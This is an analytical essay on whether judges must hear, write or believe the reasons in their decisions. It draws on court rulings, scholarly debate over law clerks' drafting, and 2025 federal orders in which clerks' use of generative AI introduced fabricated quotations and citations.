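An airline that suspected Board members of voting without considering its case could have appealed to the famous rule in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum prices for the firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms claimed that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The Supreme Court said that if this was true, the order could not stand. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, and by "hear" he meant consider. Assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who decided had to weigh it.

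The firms then got to question the Secretary, Henry Wallace, under oath. He said that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift and had read the firms' briefs and the oral argument transcript at home. His department's officials had prepared the findings, and he described the order as his own independent reaction to them. His testimony is an unusually clear account of a decider adopting reasons that others prepared. In 1938 the Court struck down the order for a different reason, that the firms had never had a fair chance to answer the government's claims.

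When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court ruled that nobody should have questioned Wallace about how he reached his decision. A litigant may not question a judge about this, and the Justices thought that an official who decides cases deserved the same respect. Together, the *Morgan* rulings require the decider to consider the evidence but usually stop the losing side from asking whether she did.

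An appeals court applied the ban to the Civil Aeronautics Board soon after Hector resigned. In *United Air Lines Inc v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1960), the court refused to order the Board to hand over material that would have exposed its members' thinking. The airline also complained that one member of the three-to-two majority had not heard the oral argument, but the court noted that he had the record.

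Friendly also applied the ban in 1974, when he wrote the opinion in a challenge to vitamin rules that a new head of the Food and Drug Administration had signed about two weeks after taking office. The challengers doubted that the new head could have read the objections in that time, but Friendly refused to let them question him. The Supreme Court recognised an exception to the ban in 1971 in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, which lets a court ask officials to explain themselves if that is the only way to review the decision effectively, or if there is strong evidence of bad faith.

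Courts are more willing to ask who took part in a decision, which does not require anyone to describe her thoughts. In *KFC National Management Corp v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974), the company had asked the Board to review a union election. The Board refused in a telegram signed "By direction of the Board". The company later learned that one member had attended the meeting, while staff assistants had represented the other two. The appeals court told the Board to state how far each member had participated, and when, and refused to enforce the Board's order. Asking who took part can reveal that an assistant voted for an absent member, but not that a member voted after ignoring the file.

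### A reason ordered from another department

In 2019 the Supreme Court examined whether an official's stated reason was his real one. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were US citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because better data would help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. If that was true, he had borrowed his reason in an ordinary way, from another department that had told his what it needed.

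The documents showed a different order of events. Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. They tried an immigration office at the Department of Justice and then the Department of Homeland Security, and both declined. The Department of Justice sent its request only after Ross spoke to the Attorney General. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, five Justices concluded that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". They sent the decision back, and the government soon dropped the question.

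The Court kept this ruling narrow. It accepted that officials can have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and may start with a preference. It also found that the evidence could have supported the decision if the stated reason had been genuine. The government lost because the sole reason it gave did not match what the record showed about how Ross had decided. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons. He quoted Friendly, for whom he had once clerked, as saying that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

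In this report's terms, the Court found the stated reasons unfaithful to the operative ones. It had blocked an order for Ross to testify, so it relied on evidence from emails, memos and other officials. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. The ruling is therefore little help to a litigant who has only the published reasons.

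### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

The Yukos case produced the most detailed evidence about who had drafted a decision. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos took Russia to arbitration, a private alternative to court, claiming that the government had deliberately bankrupted the company. In 2014 a tribunal of three arbitrators in The Hague awarded them about $50 billion.

The tribunal's assistant, a Canadian lawyer named Martin Valasek, worked about 3,000 hours on the case, more than any of the arbitrators, according to the tribunal's statement of costs. Russia asked for details of his work but did not get them, because they might reveal the tribunal's confidential deliberations. Russia then hired a linguist, Carole Chaski, who compared the award with other writing by Valasek and the arbitrators. She concluded that he had very probably written 79 percent of the section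 on preliminary objections, 65 percent of the section on liability and 71 percent of the section on damages.

Russia argued in the Dutch courts that the parties had appointed the arbitrators personally and that the arbitrators had delegated part of their job. The linguistic evidence supports only the claim about who drafted the text. Even if every percentage is right, the arbitrators could have agreed on the reasoning among themselves and told Valasek to write it up. His hours are also ambiguous, since drafting hundreds of pages takes a long time whether or not the drafter also decides anything.

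The District Court of The Hague set the award aside in 2016 because it found no valid agreement to arbitrate, and it did not rule on Valasek's role. The Court of Appeal in The Hague restored the award in 2020 and did address his role. It was willing to assume that Valasek had written a substantial part of the text, but reasoned that this did not show he had made the decisions, and that arbitrators may use an assistant's draft if they take responsibility for it. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Chaski's analysis was sound.

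Russia appealed again. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the complaint that the tribunal had not kept to its mandate, which made the lower court's ruling on that issue final (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, 2021). It sent the case to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to decide a separate question, whether the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. That court rejected the fraud allegation in 2024.

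On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, which also concerned the alleged fraud. OSK's *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (2025) explains that the judges did not examine Russia's arguments in detail, because those arguments raised no question important to the consistency or development of the law. AP (2025) reported that the court called its ruling "a definitive end" to the fight over the award. Kool and Agoub (2026), in *2025 Arbitration Year in Review The Netherlands*, also treat the Dutch proceedings as over.

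### What a losing party would have to prove

These courts mostly let someone else write a decider's reasons, as long as the decider adopts them by the time she issues the decision. They disagree more about what counts as evidence that she paid attention.

| Who writes the reasons | When | What courts require |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's lawyers, as findings of fact (US) | After the judge announces the result | Adoption by the judge, ideally after she has guided the draft and heard the loser's objections |
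| The winner's lawyers, as a full opinion (Third Circuit) | Before the ruling | An opinion that shows the judge's own reasoning |
| One side's lawyers (Canada) | Before the ruling | Nothing more, unless the challenger shows that the judge did not address the issues |
| Agency staff (US) | Before the order | Participation by the members, whom courts presume to have considered the evidence |
| Agency lawyers (US) | After the order | A new decision by the agency |
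| A tribunal's assistant (Netherlands) | Before the arbitrators sign | Arbitrators who take responsibility for the award |

Bright and the defendants in *Cojocaru* could prove copying because the lawyers' submissions were in the court file, where anyone could count the paragraphs that matched the judgment. A law clerk's draft stays in chambers, so the wholesaler in the contract case has nothing to compare with the opinion. Russia faced the same problem and had to rely on billing records and statistics about writing style.

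If the wholesaler's judge signed without reading, she failed the duty that the Supreme Court set out in *Morgan* and would fail the Canadian test. The wholesaler would still probably lose a challenge, because the opinion cites the transcript and answers his arguments, as an attentive judge's opinion would, and he is not allowed to ask her what she did. The clerk's good work makes her failure harder to prove, since a careless clerk might have left a mistake for him to find.

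The judge who read the draft, doubted it and signed anyway is even safer, because she did consider the issues. Nearly all of these tests concern whether the decider considered the case and took responsibility for the reasons. The census case is the only one in which a court asked whether the stated reason was the decider's actual reason, and that court had internal emails as evidence.

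## Arguments over whether a judge must write the reasons

A judge who considers a case and then signs her clerk's draft has usually done all that the courts require. Many judges and scholars think she owes the parties more, but they disagree about what. Some say she should write the opinion herself, because writing might expose a flaw in her reasoning. Others are satisfied if she directs the work well, or if she checks the finished reasons and accepts them. Some care more about whether she believes the reasons than about who wrote them. Others think an opinion belongs to the court, so it hardly matters who wrote it.

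### An opinion as the court's act

Orin Kerr, the law professor who blogged about the *Bright* ruling, defended the last of these views in April 2026, after using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare two published transcripts of the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (2026) describes about 30 rounds of prompting, which produced a 22-page memo. Kerr asked his readers whether he was its author, its co-author or only its prompter. Daniel Solove, another law professor, replied that "Claude is just a law clerk" and asked how Kerr differed from a judge, who also directs the writing of a text and puts her name on it.

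Kerr replies in *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that opinions and scholarship have different norms of authorship. He imagines an appeal before Judges Ay, Bee and Cee. Their published ruling binds later panels because three authorised judges issued it, regardless of which judge signed it or whether any did. Readers also understand that an opinion signed by Judge Cee expresses something Ay and Bee could accept. A scholar, by contrast, claims to be giving her own view. Kerr compares her to a jazz saxophonist, whose audience would feel cheated if he played a John Coltrane recording on his phone when his turn came to solo.

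The practice of joining a colleague's opinion supports Kerr's view well, since nobody accuses judges of neglecting their work when they adopt reasons from another chambers. Dane mentions an extreme case, *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), in which all nine Justices signed one opinion to show that they were united against Southern resistance to desegregation. Justice Brennan did most of the drafting. Readers could tell from the signatures that all nine Justices endorsed the opinion, but not who had written it.

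But a judge who joins an opinion usually assumes that the colleague who signed it has studied the case closely. If that colleague only skimmed her clerk's draft, all three judges on the panel may be relying on one young lawyer's reading of the trial transcript. Joining shows that a judge need not write the reasons she supports, but it doesn't show that a court can do without a judge who has examined them.

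Dane compares judges with the rest of government. Alexander Hamilton drafted George Washington's farewell address, and the White House now lists speechwriters on its staff. Lawyers employed by Congress draft its statutes. Hardly anyone thinks presidents or legislators should do this writing themselves, yet people still admire the reason Justice Louis Brandeis supposedly gave for the public's respect for the Supreme Court: "Because we do our own work."

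Dane suggests two reasons for the difference. First, a legislator may know nothing about drafting statutes and so need a specialist, while a judge and her clerk are both lawyers with the same kind of training. Second, people commonly think of a legislature as exercising political will, which the text of a statute then carries out, but they expect a judge to reason and look for that reasoning in her opinion. If the clerk works out the argument, the clerk may have done the essential part of judging. Dane also worries that a long series of clerks could disrupt the continuity that a judge's thinking should have over her career.

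He qualifies this contrast because legislatures also reason, and judges make choices that the law does not dictate. He thinks an opinion is more than decoration for the result, but he doesn't treat every phrase in it as the judge's reasoning.

Kerr and Dane also disagree about what a signature does. Kerr is right that it adds nothing to a ruling's force as precedent, but lawyers use the name to connect opinions written decades apart, as the Justices did with Brennan's name in *Hobby Lobby*. Dane would keep signed opinions, even though clerks write many of them, because they let judges speak separately while the court announces a single ruling.

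A harder problem for Kerr's view is that judges sometimes give an opinion less weight because a clerk wrote it. In 2004 Alex Kozinski, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, wrote to the committee on appellate rules about the short, nonprecedential opinions that appeals courts use for routine cases. He argued that nobody should cite them as the court's view, since they gave only "the bare result as explicated by some law clerk or staff attorney". Yet three authorised judges had issued each one. Kerr could answer that the court had chosen not to make them precedents, which is also a formality. But Kozinski supported that choice because the judges had not settled on the wording. If he was right, part of an opinion's authority depends on the judges' attention, which the formalities are supposed to guarantee.

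In the contract case, the opinion has the same legal force in all three endings, as Kerr's argument implies. But his argument also gives no reason to object to the judge who signed without reading. A defender could reply that an opinion can be valid even if the judge behaved badly in producing it, just as a statute is valid even if half the legislators never read it. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what a judge ought to do before she signs.

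### The judge as chief executive

Lat thinks a judge should act like the head of a company. In his novel *Supreme Ambitions*, a fictional appeals judge calls herself the CEO of her chambers. She decides how a case should come out and her team carries out the decision, just as a president decides whom to fight but does not drive a tank. In his essay, Lat defends a version of this view for the federal appeals courts only.

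His first argument is about workload. By one estimate, an appeals judge in the 2010s had a caseload 600 percent larger than her predecessor's in 1960. Editing a draft takes much less time than writing one, so a judge whose clerks write the drafts can apply her experience to more cases.

Lat also argues that the United States chooses managers as judges. A 2014 report on active federal appeals judges found that only 6.7 percent had been law professors immediately before their appointment. About 32 percent had held another federal judicial post, 26 percent had been in private practice and 18 percent had been state judges. Most of them were used to editing other lawyers' drafts. Posner and Easterbrook, the judges best known for writing their own opinions, were both former professors. Lat says that if the public wants judges who write, it should select them for that skill.

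Finally, Lat argues that good editing can make the text the judge's own. According to a tribute he quotes, Scalia did not write most of his first drafts but revised them "mercilessly". Kozinski's opinions could go through fifty drafts. Sykes says she often writes 60 to 75 percent of the final text of her precedential opinions herself, but edits routine ones lightly.

An opinion is not necessarily better because the judge wrote it. As a Supreme Court clerk, Posner thought the opinions of William Douglas, who wrote his own, were the weakest. He was impressed by several of Brennan's and later learned that a clerk had written them.

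Lat applies his view to a simple appeal in which existing law plainly controls and practically every judge would affirm. The clerk writes a three-page, nonprecedential decision, and the judge reads it and issues it unedited. Lat sees nothing wrong with this if the ruling is correct on the facts and the law. His view is hard to dispute, because the judge and the clerk could not realistically differ over the grounds, and rewriting the decision would take time from a case that needs it more.

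The analogy works less well when a decision could rest on several grounds. The judge in Lat's novel doesn't want to spend time deciding which case to cite for a familiar legal standard, a detail a manager can leave to her staff. The judge in the contract case leaves her clerk a much larger choice when she says only "affirm". She decides who wins, but the clerk chooses the ground, which matters more to people outside the case. A judge who follows Lat's advice therefore has to choose the ground herself, or at least look for alternatives when she reviews the draft.

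Posner doubts that review is enough. He argues that whoever writes the first draft controls the final version more than an editor realises, because the editor tends to keep the draft's structure and authorities. An editor can also miss what the draft leaves out. In one ending of the contract case, the wholesaler's lawyer had mentioned trade practice in his closing speech. If the clerk's draft did not discuss the speech, a judge could improve every sentence without learning that the procedural ground was doubtful.

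The workload argument is also weakest for the Supreme Court, which was deciding roughly 80 cases a year when Lat wrote, or about nine majority opinions for each Justice. Dane cites two critics, Stuart Taylor and Benjamin Wittes, who proposed in 2006 that each Justice have only one clerk, who would not do any of the writing. The Justices also write dissents and consider requests for review, but they cannot claim to need clerks' drafts for the same reason as a judge with two decisions a day.

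Even a busy appeals judge could instead write less, as Lipez of the First Circuit says he would without clerks. The losing party would get fewer reasons, but they would more likely be the judge's own. Lat and Lipez prefer the fuller explanation. Their preference makes sense if the judge checks the added reasons, since otherwise those may only show how thorough the clerk was.

### What a judge must do to adopt a draft

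Lipez says he has no reservations about calling an opinion he produces with a clerk his own. He decides the case after preparing for argument, gives the clerk initial directions and spends many hours rewriting the draft. On this view, the reasons become his because he has reviewed and endorsed them, whoever first put them into words.

The legal scholars Paul Kahn and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, whom Dane quotes, go further. They deny that a clerk is the author even if she wrote every word, because "Authorship is not the act of drafting, but a social practice of accountability." This explains why lawyers study what Justice Brennan thought and not what his clerks did. It also fits a colleague who joins an opinion and so becomes answerable for it too. But a judge who signs without reading is just as answerable, so if accountability were enough for adoption, a judge could adopt an opinion she had never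 read.

Some judges describe much more demanding habits. Milton Shadur, a federal trial judge in Chicago, occasionally thanked a clerk by name in an opinion for drafting it, but he insisted that he reworked every clerk's draft word by word and read every authority his opinions cited. Martin, the Eleventh Circuit judge, sits down with the clerk and asks questions about the draft. If she doesn't understand something, the clerk teaches her until she does. This regularly takes several meetings, as she rereads the cases and parts of the record. She admits she spends less time on drafts that seem correct and easy to follow.

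It would be hard to hold every judge to Shadur's standard. He issued about 11,000 opinions in 37 years, or roughly 300 a year, though many were probably short. The only evidence that he read every case they cited is his own statement. Still, the two judges' habits suggest what a more modest standard should include.

The judge should understand the argument well enough to explain it to the losing lawyer without the draft in front of her. She should also check the facts and authorities the argument depends on. In the contract case, that means reading the parts of the transcript where trade usage might have come up, including the closing speeches. Reading the draft closely is no substitute, because the sentence "the wholesaler did not raise this at trial" looks the same whether it is true or false.

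The judge also needs to compare the draft's ground with her own. If she replaces her reading of the contract with a procedural point, she should know why it is better, or at least why it is a proper basis for the decision. Otherwise she may be accepting it only because the clerk has already written it up.

Finally, she must be willing to change the result if she finds no adequate reason for it. Her vote need not depend on every reason she adopts. The judge whom the clerk persuades can adopt the procedural ground even though she would still affirm because of the contract's wording. But a judge who would affirm whatever she found has not really reviewed the reasons for affirming, since she has only chosen how to present the decision.

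An outsider might look for evidence of review in the drafts a judge rejects, just as the Canadian Supreme Court looked to the arguments that Groves had rejected. If a judge has not changed the ground a clerk gave for a decision in ten years, she may not be checking very hard, or she may have given such clear instructions that she never needed to change it. Her record of changes would therefore mean little without a record of her instructions.

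A judge who checks everything in a clerk's draft before adopting it saves less time by delegating, but she still doesn't have to find the authorities or write the text. Defenders of adoption and Posner disagree about whether she loses something valuable by not writing it herself.

### What a judge may learn by writing

Judges say that a decision "won't write" if it fails when they try to explain it. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, who thought that most judges had experienced this.

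Posner's plausible explanation is that a writer who rereads her own words begins to imagine how others would react to them. He also thinks that writing produces new ideas. A judge who leaves the writing to a clerk loses the chance to have those ideas, and may not understand her own opinion very well when she has to apply it in a later case.

He doubts that the clerk will make up for the loss. In an example that Lat repeats, the clerk advises the judge before the hearing, the judges vote, and the clerk notices a problem while drafting. To report it, the clerk would have to admit that the earlier advice was bad. Even without that embarrassment, clerks tend to think their job is to write a brief for the side the judge has chosen. Gulati and Posner say that few clerks are bold enough to tell a judge that the arguments for her vote are too weak and that she should change it.

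Domnarski, a lawyer and biographer of Posner, argues in *The Taciturn Judge* (2007) that judges who don't write their own opinions are betraying their craft. In a later column, which Lat quotes, he says that signing an opinion the judge did not write is "not quite plagiarism" but cannot be legitimate. He cites Judge Henry Friendly, who said he wrote his own opinions because "they pay me to do that".

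Domnarski's objection has two parts that need different remedies. If the problem is that readers think the judge wrote the opinion, the court could name the clerk, as Swiss judgments do. Naming the clerk would not help if writing is part of a judge's job. But Friendly's remark shows only how one admired judge saw the job, and the judges Lat describes as managers see it differently. To persuade them, Domnarski needs a reason why judging requires writing, and the best is Posner's claim that writing improves the decision.

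Oldfather shows that some decisions are legitimate without written reasons. Trial judges rule on evidence in the middle of a hearing, and the Supreme Court refuses most requests for review without an opinion. English judges traditionally explained their decisions aloud, largely without a prepared text. American courts came to rely on writing partly because the country was large and had too few trained barristers. In *Bright*, the Third Circuit told Schwab that an opinion proves to the parties that the judge wrestled with their claims, but from 1989 to 1996 it had disposed of roughly 60 percent of its caseload with one-sentence orders.

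Oldfather concludes that writing usually improves a decision or leaves it unchanged, but makes some decisions worse, an effect psychologists call "verbal overshadowing". He draws on psychological research into what happens when people put their thoughts into words. Earlier writers on the subject, many of them judges, assumed that writing could only help a decision, he observes.

The best-known example is a 1990 study by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then wrote a description of the robber's face. In the first experiment, 38 percent of those who wrote a description later picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64 percent of those who did not. More than twenty laboratories repeated that experiment for a 2014 report and found a smaller gap of about 16 percentage points. One explanation is that words capture a face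 badly, and people who describe it then rely on their description instead of their memory.

Oldfather also discusses the theory that people make some complex choices better when they stop thinking about them consciously. In 2015, after he wrote, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues reported a large replication study that found no such advantage.

Recognising a robber is very different from deciding an appeal, and Oldfather warns against generalising too freely from laboratory experiments. He expects writing to do most harm where a decision depends on complicated facts and a judgment that is hard to put into words. A trial judge's sense of whether a witness is lying might be an example, but judges often issue no opinion on such questions. Both grounds in the contract case depend on reading a text carefully, so writing should help there.

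But the face experiment compares people who write with people who don't. To measure what is lost when judges delegate writing, researchers would have to compare judges who write with judges who edit a clerk's draft. A judge who edits also works with words, and she might notice the same flaw while cutting a paragraph or questioning the clerk, as Martin does. Oldfather does not claim to have settled this. He says that, on the traditional view, courts lose something when judges stop writing, but that the time they save may be worth more.

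One reply to Posner is that a clerk can test the decision by drafting the opinion, then tell the judge if the reasoning fails. Posner accidentally did something similar as a clerk, when his mistaken draft in *Sanders* persuaded Brennan and other Justices to change their votes. A clerk may even be a better tester than the judge, since she has no vote of her own to defend. But she has to recognise that the argument has failed, and the judge has to want to hear it. A judge can make this easier by asking each clerk for the best argument against the draft.

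Lat points out that a judge who writes her own opinions also depends on her clerks' courage. Clerks may be reluctant to criticise a text their employer has just written. Posner tried to reduce this reluctance by having his clerks call him by his first name. Whether the judge or the clerk writes the draft, the arrangement doesn't work well if the clerk is afraid of the judge.

In the contract case, even an honest and confident clerk leaves the argument that convinced the judge untested. The clerk easily writes an opinion on the procedural ground, so there is no difficulty to report. That opinion shows that some argument supports the result. But nobody has tried to write out the judge's own argument about the meaning of "days", and it might have failed partway through.

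If the judge had told the clerk her reason, the clerk would have tested it by trying to write it up. How much a court loses when a judge delegates the writing therefore depends partly on what she tells the clerk. A judge who gives both the outcome and the reason keeps more of the benefit of writing than one who gives only the outcome, even if a clerk writes the whole opinion in both cases.

### Reasons the judge believes

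A judge can write an opinion without believing the reasons in it. In his 2008 article *Judicial Sincerity*, the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman argues that judges have a duty to believe the legal reasons they give for their decisions. He bases this duty on the need for public justification. A court uses the power of the state against the losing party, who is entitled to a justification that he and others can examine. If the judge gives reasons she doesn't accept, they can't examine her actual justification.

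Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity from candour. A sincere judge believes the reasons she gives, while a fully candid one also discloses reasons she could have kept to herself. The judge whom the clerk persuades is sincere because she believes the procedural ground is sufficient, but she is not fully candid because she doesn't mention the wording. Only a duty stronger than sincerity would require her to mention it.

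Sincerity is also a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a judge can believe the reason she states without having decided for that reason. She may sincerely believe that a legal ground justifies her decision even though she voted for the buyer out of sympathy. She is also sincere when she follows a precedent she thinks was a mistake, as long as she believes that it binds her.

A judge can sincerely sign an opinion her clerk wrote, since she can come to believe its argument. But delegation makes insincerity easier, because the judge in the contract case only has to leave in a sentence she thinks is false, not write it herself. That judge breaks Schwartzman's rule by signing if she thinks the procedural ground is false, but not if she only prefers her own ground.

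Mathilde Cohen, another legal scholar, argues in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, a 2010 article, that officials who must give reasons do not always have to believe them. Some of the best cases for her position come from courts with several members. Suppose one judge on the contract panel accepts only the argument about wording, another accepts only the procedural argument, and the third would reverse. Two judges want to affirm, but neither ground has a majority. If the first judge joined an opinion on the procedural ground, the court could give the wholesaler a single explanation, and later panels would know what the case decided.

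In American courts, the first judge has an honest alternative. She can vote to affirm and write separately to say that she does so because of the wording. The buyer still wins, and the wholesaler learns why each judge voted against him, but later courts have no majority reasoning to follow. That loss may be serious in a case that many people are waiting for, but here it hardly seems to justify telling the wholesaler something false about his own trial.

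Cohen's position is stronger for a court that issues one judgment with no separate opinions, such as the Court of Justice of the European Union. Judges there cannot explain a disagreement in public, so some must at times endorse reasons they reject. Readers who know how the court works can treat the judgment as what its members could agree on. They have less reason to read an American opinion that way, because a judge who disagreed could have written a separate opinion.

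Neither scholar's argument does much to defend a judge who signs an opinion without reading it. She doesn't believe the procedural ground, because she doesn't know what it is. She also cannot claim that, for the sake of her court or later litigants, she accepted a reason she doubted, because she never considered it.

### The composer and the person committed

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "author" for more than one role. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles in his 1979 essay *Footing*. The animator voices the words, the author chooses the ideas and the wording, and the principal is the person whose beliefs the words express and who is committed to what is said. When a president reads a speechwriter's text aloud, the president is the animator and the principal, while the speechwriter is largely the author.

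A judge who announces a clerk's opinion from the bench is in much the same position. This removes most of the conflict between Domnarski, who says that judges put their names on opinions they did not write, and Kahn and Brennan-Marquez, who say that the clerk is not the author. By author, Kahn and Brennan-Marquez mean whoever answers for the text, while Domnarski is talking about who composed it.

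The distinction also clarifies Kerr's point to Solove that readers of scholarship expect the person committed to an article to have composed it, while readers of opinions don't need to expect this of a judge. His point describes readers' expectations but doesn't show that they are justified. Posner could accept all of Goffman's labels and still argue that a judge should compose the opinions she is committed to, because writing them would help her reason better.

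Goffman's roles also combine things that can be separate in a judge's chambers. His author chooses both the ideas and the words, but a judge may dictate the ground for a decision and leave the words to a clerk. His principal both believes the text and is committed to it, but in the contract case, one can be present without the other.

| What happens to the clerk's draft | Who composed it | Whom it commits | Does the judge believe its ground? |
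|---|---|---|---|
| It persuades the judge | The clerk | The judge and her colleagues | Yes |
| She doubts it but signs | The clerk | The judge and her colleagues | Not fully, and perhaps not at all |
| She signs without reading | The clerk | The judge and her colleagues | She has no view |

Kerr's argument is about whether the judge is committed to the reasons, which is the third column of the table and is the same in every row. Schwartzman's is about whether the judge believes them, which is the last column. Goffman's term "principal" covers both commitment and belief, so applying it does not settle whether a judge who is committed to a reason must also believe it.

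## Judges' chambers that draft with AI

A judge who has a clerk write an opinion also depends on how the clerk writes it. In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations. Both later acknowledged that someone in their chambers had used generative AI. In one case, a law clerk had used it to prepare a draft.

The public knows this because Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges that October to ask what had happened. They answered through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal courts' central agency. Judges rarely describe in public how a particular ruling was written. These two did so under heavy criticism, which gave them a reason to blame office procedure.

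### Two early drafts on the public docket

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a trial judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. As Grassley (2025) recounts in his letter to Neals, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. That last kind of error favoured Neals's own refusal to dismiss.

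In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but an early draft reached the docket, the court's public list of filings, before any review. Neals had previously told staff orally that they could not use generative AI for research or drafting, and he has now put the ban in writing.

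On 19 August he issued a new opinion and again refused to dismiss the case. He acknowledged in a footnote that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. The footnote does not mention the false quotations or ChatGPT.

Henry Wingate, a trial judge in Mississippi, was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025 he issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked parts of the law until he could hold a fuller hearing. Two days later the state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order, and he replaced it. They also asked him for an explanation and asked him to put the first version back on the docket. He refused both requests and called the errors clerical, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

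Wingate (2025) did not mention AI until his answer to Senator Grassley. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes its own answers, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone out before the usual review. He explained that by "clerical" he had meant that his chambers had failed to confirm some information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. The senator thus received an explanation that the state, a party to the case, had requested but not received.

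Wingate did not ban the tool, but a second clerk now reviews every draft before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases is probably a better safeguard against invented ones than a ban, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. A ban works only if staff obey it, and Neals's intern had already ignored one. Neither measure would reveal that a clerk had chosen a ground the judge never considered.

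A complete ban would also be hard to define. Both judges mention that their clerks check citations with a commercial tool that has AI built in. Neals distinguishes between asking AI to generate text and using ordinary research tools that now include it. But his intern used ChatGPT for research, and invented quotations still ended up in the opinion.

Neither judge says whether he read the draft issued under his name. If Wingate did not, he was like the judge in the contract case who signs without reading, and for three days his order blocked a state law for reasons no judge had adopted. The wholesaler in the contract case could not have found out, but Mississippi's lawyers noticed a problem because the order named people who were not in the lawsuit.

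Both orders came to light because their mistakes were obvious. The lawyers would have had no reason to complain about an AI draft that cited real cases and quoted them correctly. The two orders therefore show that AI text can pass through a judge's chambers unchecked, but not how often this happens.

### What was in the Mississippi orders

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, ruled on Wingate's case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, on 22 October 2026. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion lists the errors in the first order, and *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes them. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials in roles in which nobody had sued them. It also cited sworn written declarations from four people who did not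 appear in the record and, in Smith's words, "may not even exist".

The order also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It claimed without evidence that the law had already led three colleges and universities to cancel DEI programmes. Wingate's clerk had supposedly used Perplexity to summarise the docket, but the parties' names and the list of declarations are among the easiest things to check there.

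The replacement removed this material but kept the original date of 20 July. Smith wrote that the appeals court was lucky to have the first version. Wingate had taken it off the public docket, and a copy remained there only because the state's lawyers had attached one to a later motion.

The replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case presented as a 1974 ruling by another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month, but Wingate did not remove it.

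This makes his later explanation harder to accept. He told Grassley that the problem arose because chambers had issued a draft instead of the finished opinion. If the replacement was the finished opinion, either the usual review missed a citation to a nonexistent case, or chambers skipped the review a second time, after the state's lawyers had warned it about errors.

In August, Wingate held a two-day hearing on whether to block the law for longer. The plaintiffs called three witnesses, and the state called none. He then granted a preliminary injunction, to last until the case ended. His opinion in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025) "generally incorporates by reference" the analysis in his restraining order, including the citation to *Cousins*, and then adds several pages of new reasons.

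### Whether the false material had affected the decision

The state appealed. Ten days before the argument, the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether a different trial judge should take over because of the AI errors. At the hearing on 31 August 2026, Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, if he thought the matter was serious. McDuff agreed, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order, according to Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*.

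McDuff was separating the decision from its explanation, and the timing gives his view some support. Wingate had heard the lawyers argue on 24 June, almost four weeks before the order came out. He could have made up his mind then, for reasons of his own, and left the clerk to write an explanation that fitted the decision. He had also told the parties that the false claims had no bearing on his reasoning.

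One of the appeals judges questioned whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). Nobody could give the panel much evidence either way beyond Wingate's own word, and courts do not normally let the parties question a judge about how he decided.

Some of the false material looks relevant to questions that Wingate had to answer. To block the law, he had to find that the plaintiffs were likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order. Three institutions cancelling programmes would be good evidence of harm. The plaintiffs' main legal argument was that the law was too vague to follow, and FindLaw points out that inventing phrases from the law could affect the vagueness analysis. Wingate may never have relied on these claims.

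If he was right that the deleted passages had no bearing on his decision, the first order gave the state several reasons he had not relied on. He may not have relied on the paragraphs he kept either. A judge who has decided to block a law can delete any paragraph from the order and still block it, so deleting some reasons does not show that he relied on the others.

If the judge was wrong, his decision had rested partly on false facts, and he would have needed to consider whether the true ones were enough to support it. He replaced the order within three days and reached the same result. He could have done so either because he reconsidered and found enough support or because he never reconsidered. The replacement did not explain why the result still held without the facts it omitted.

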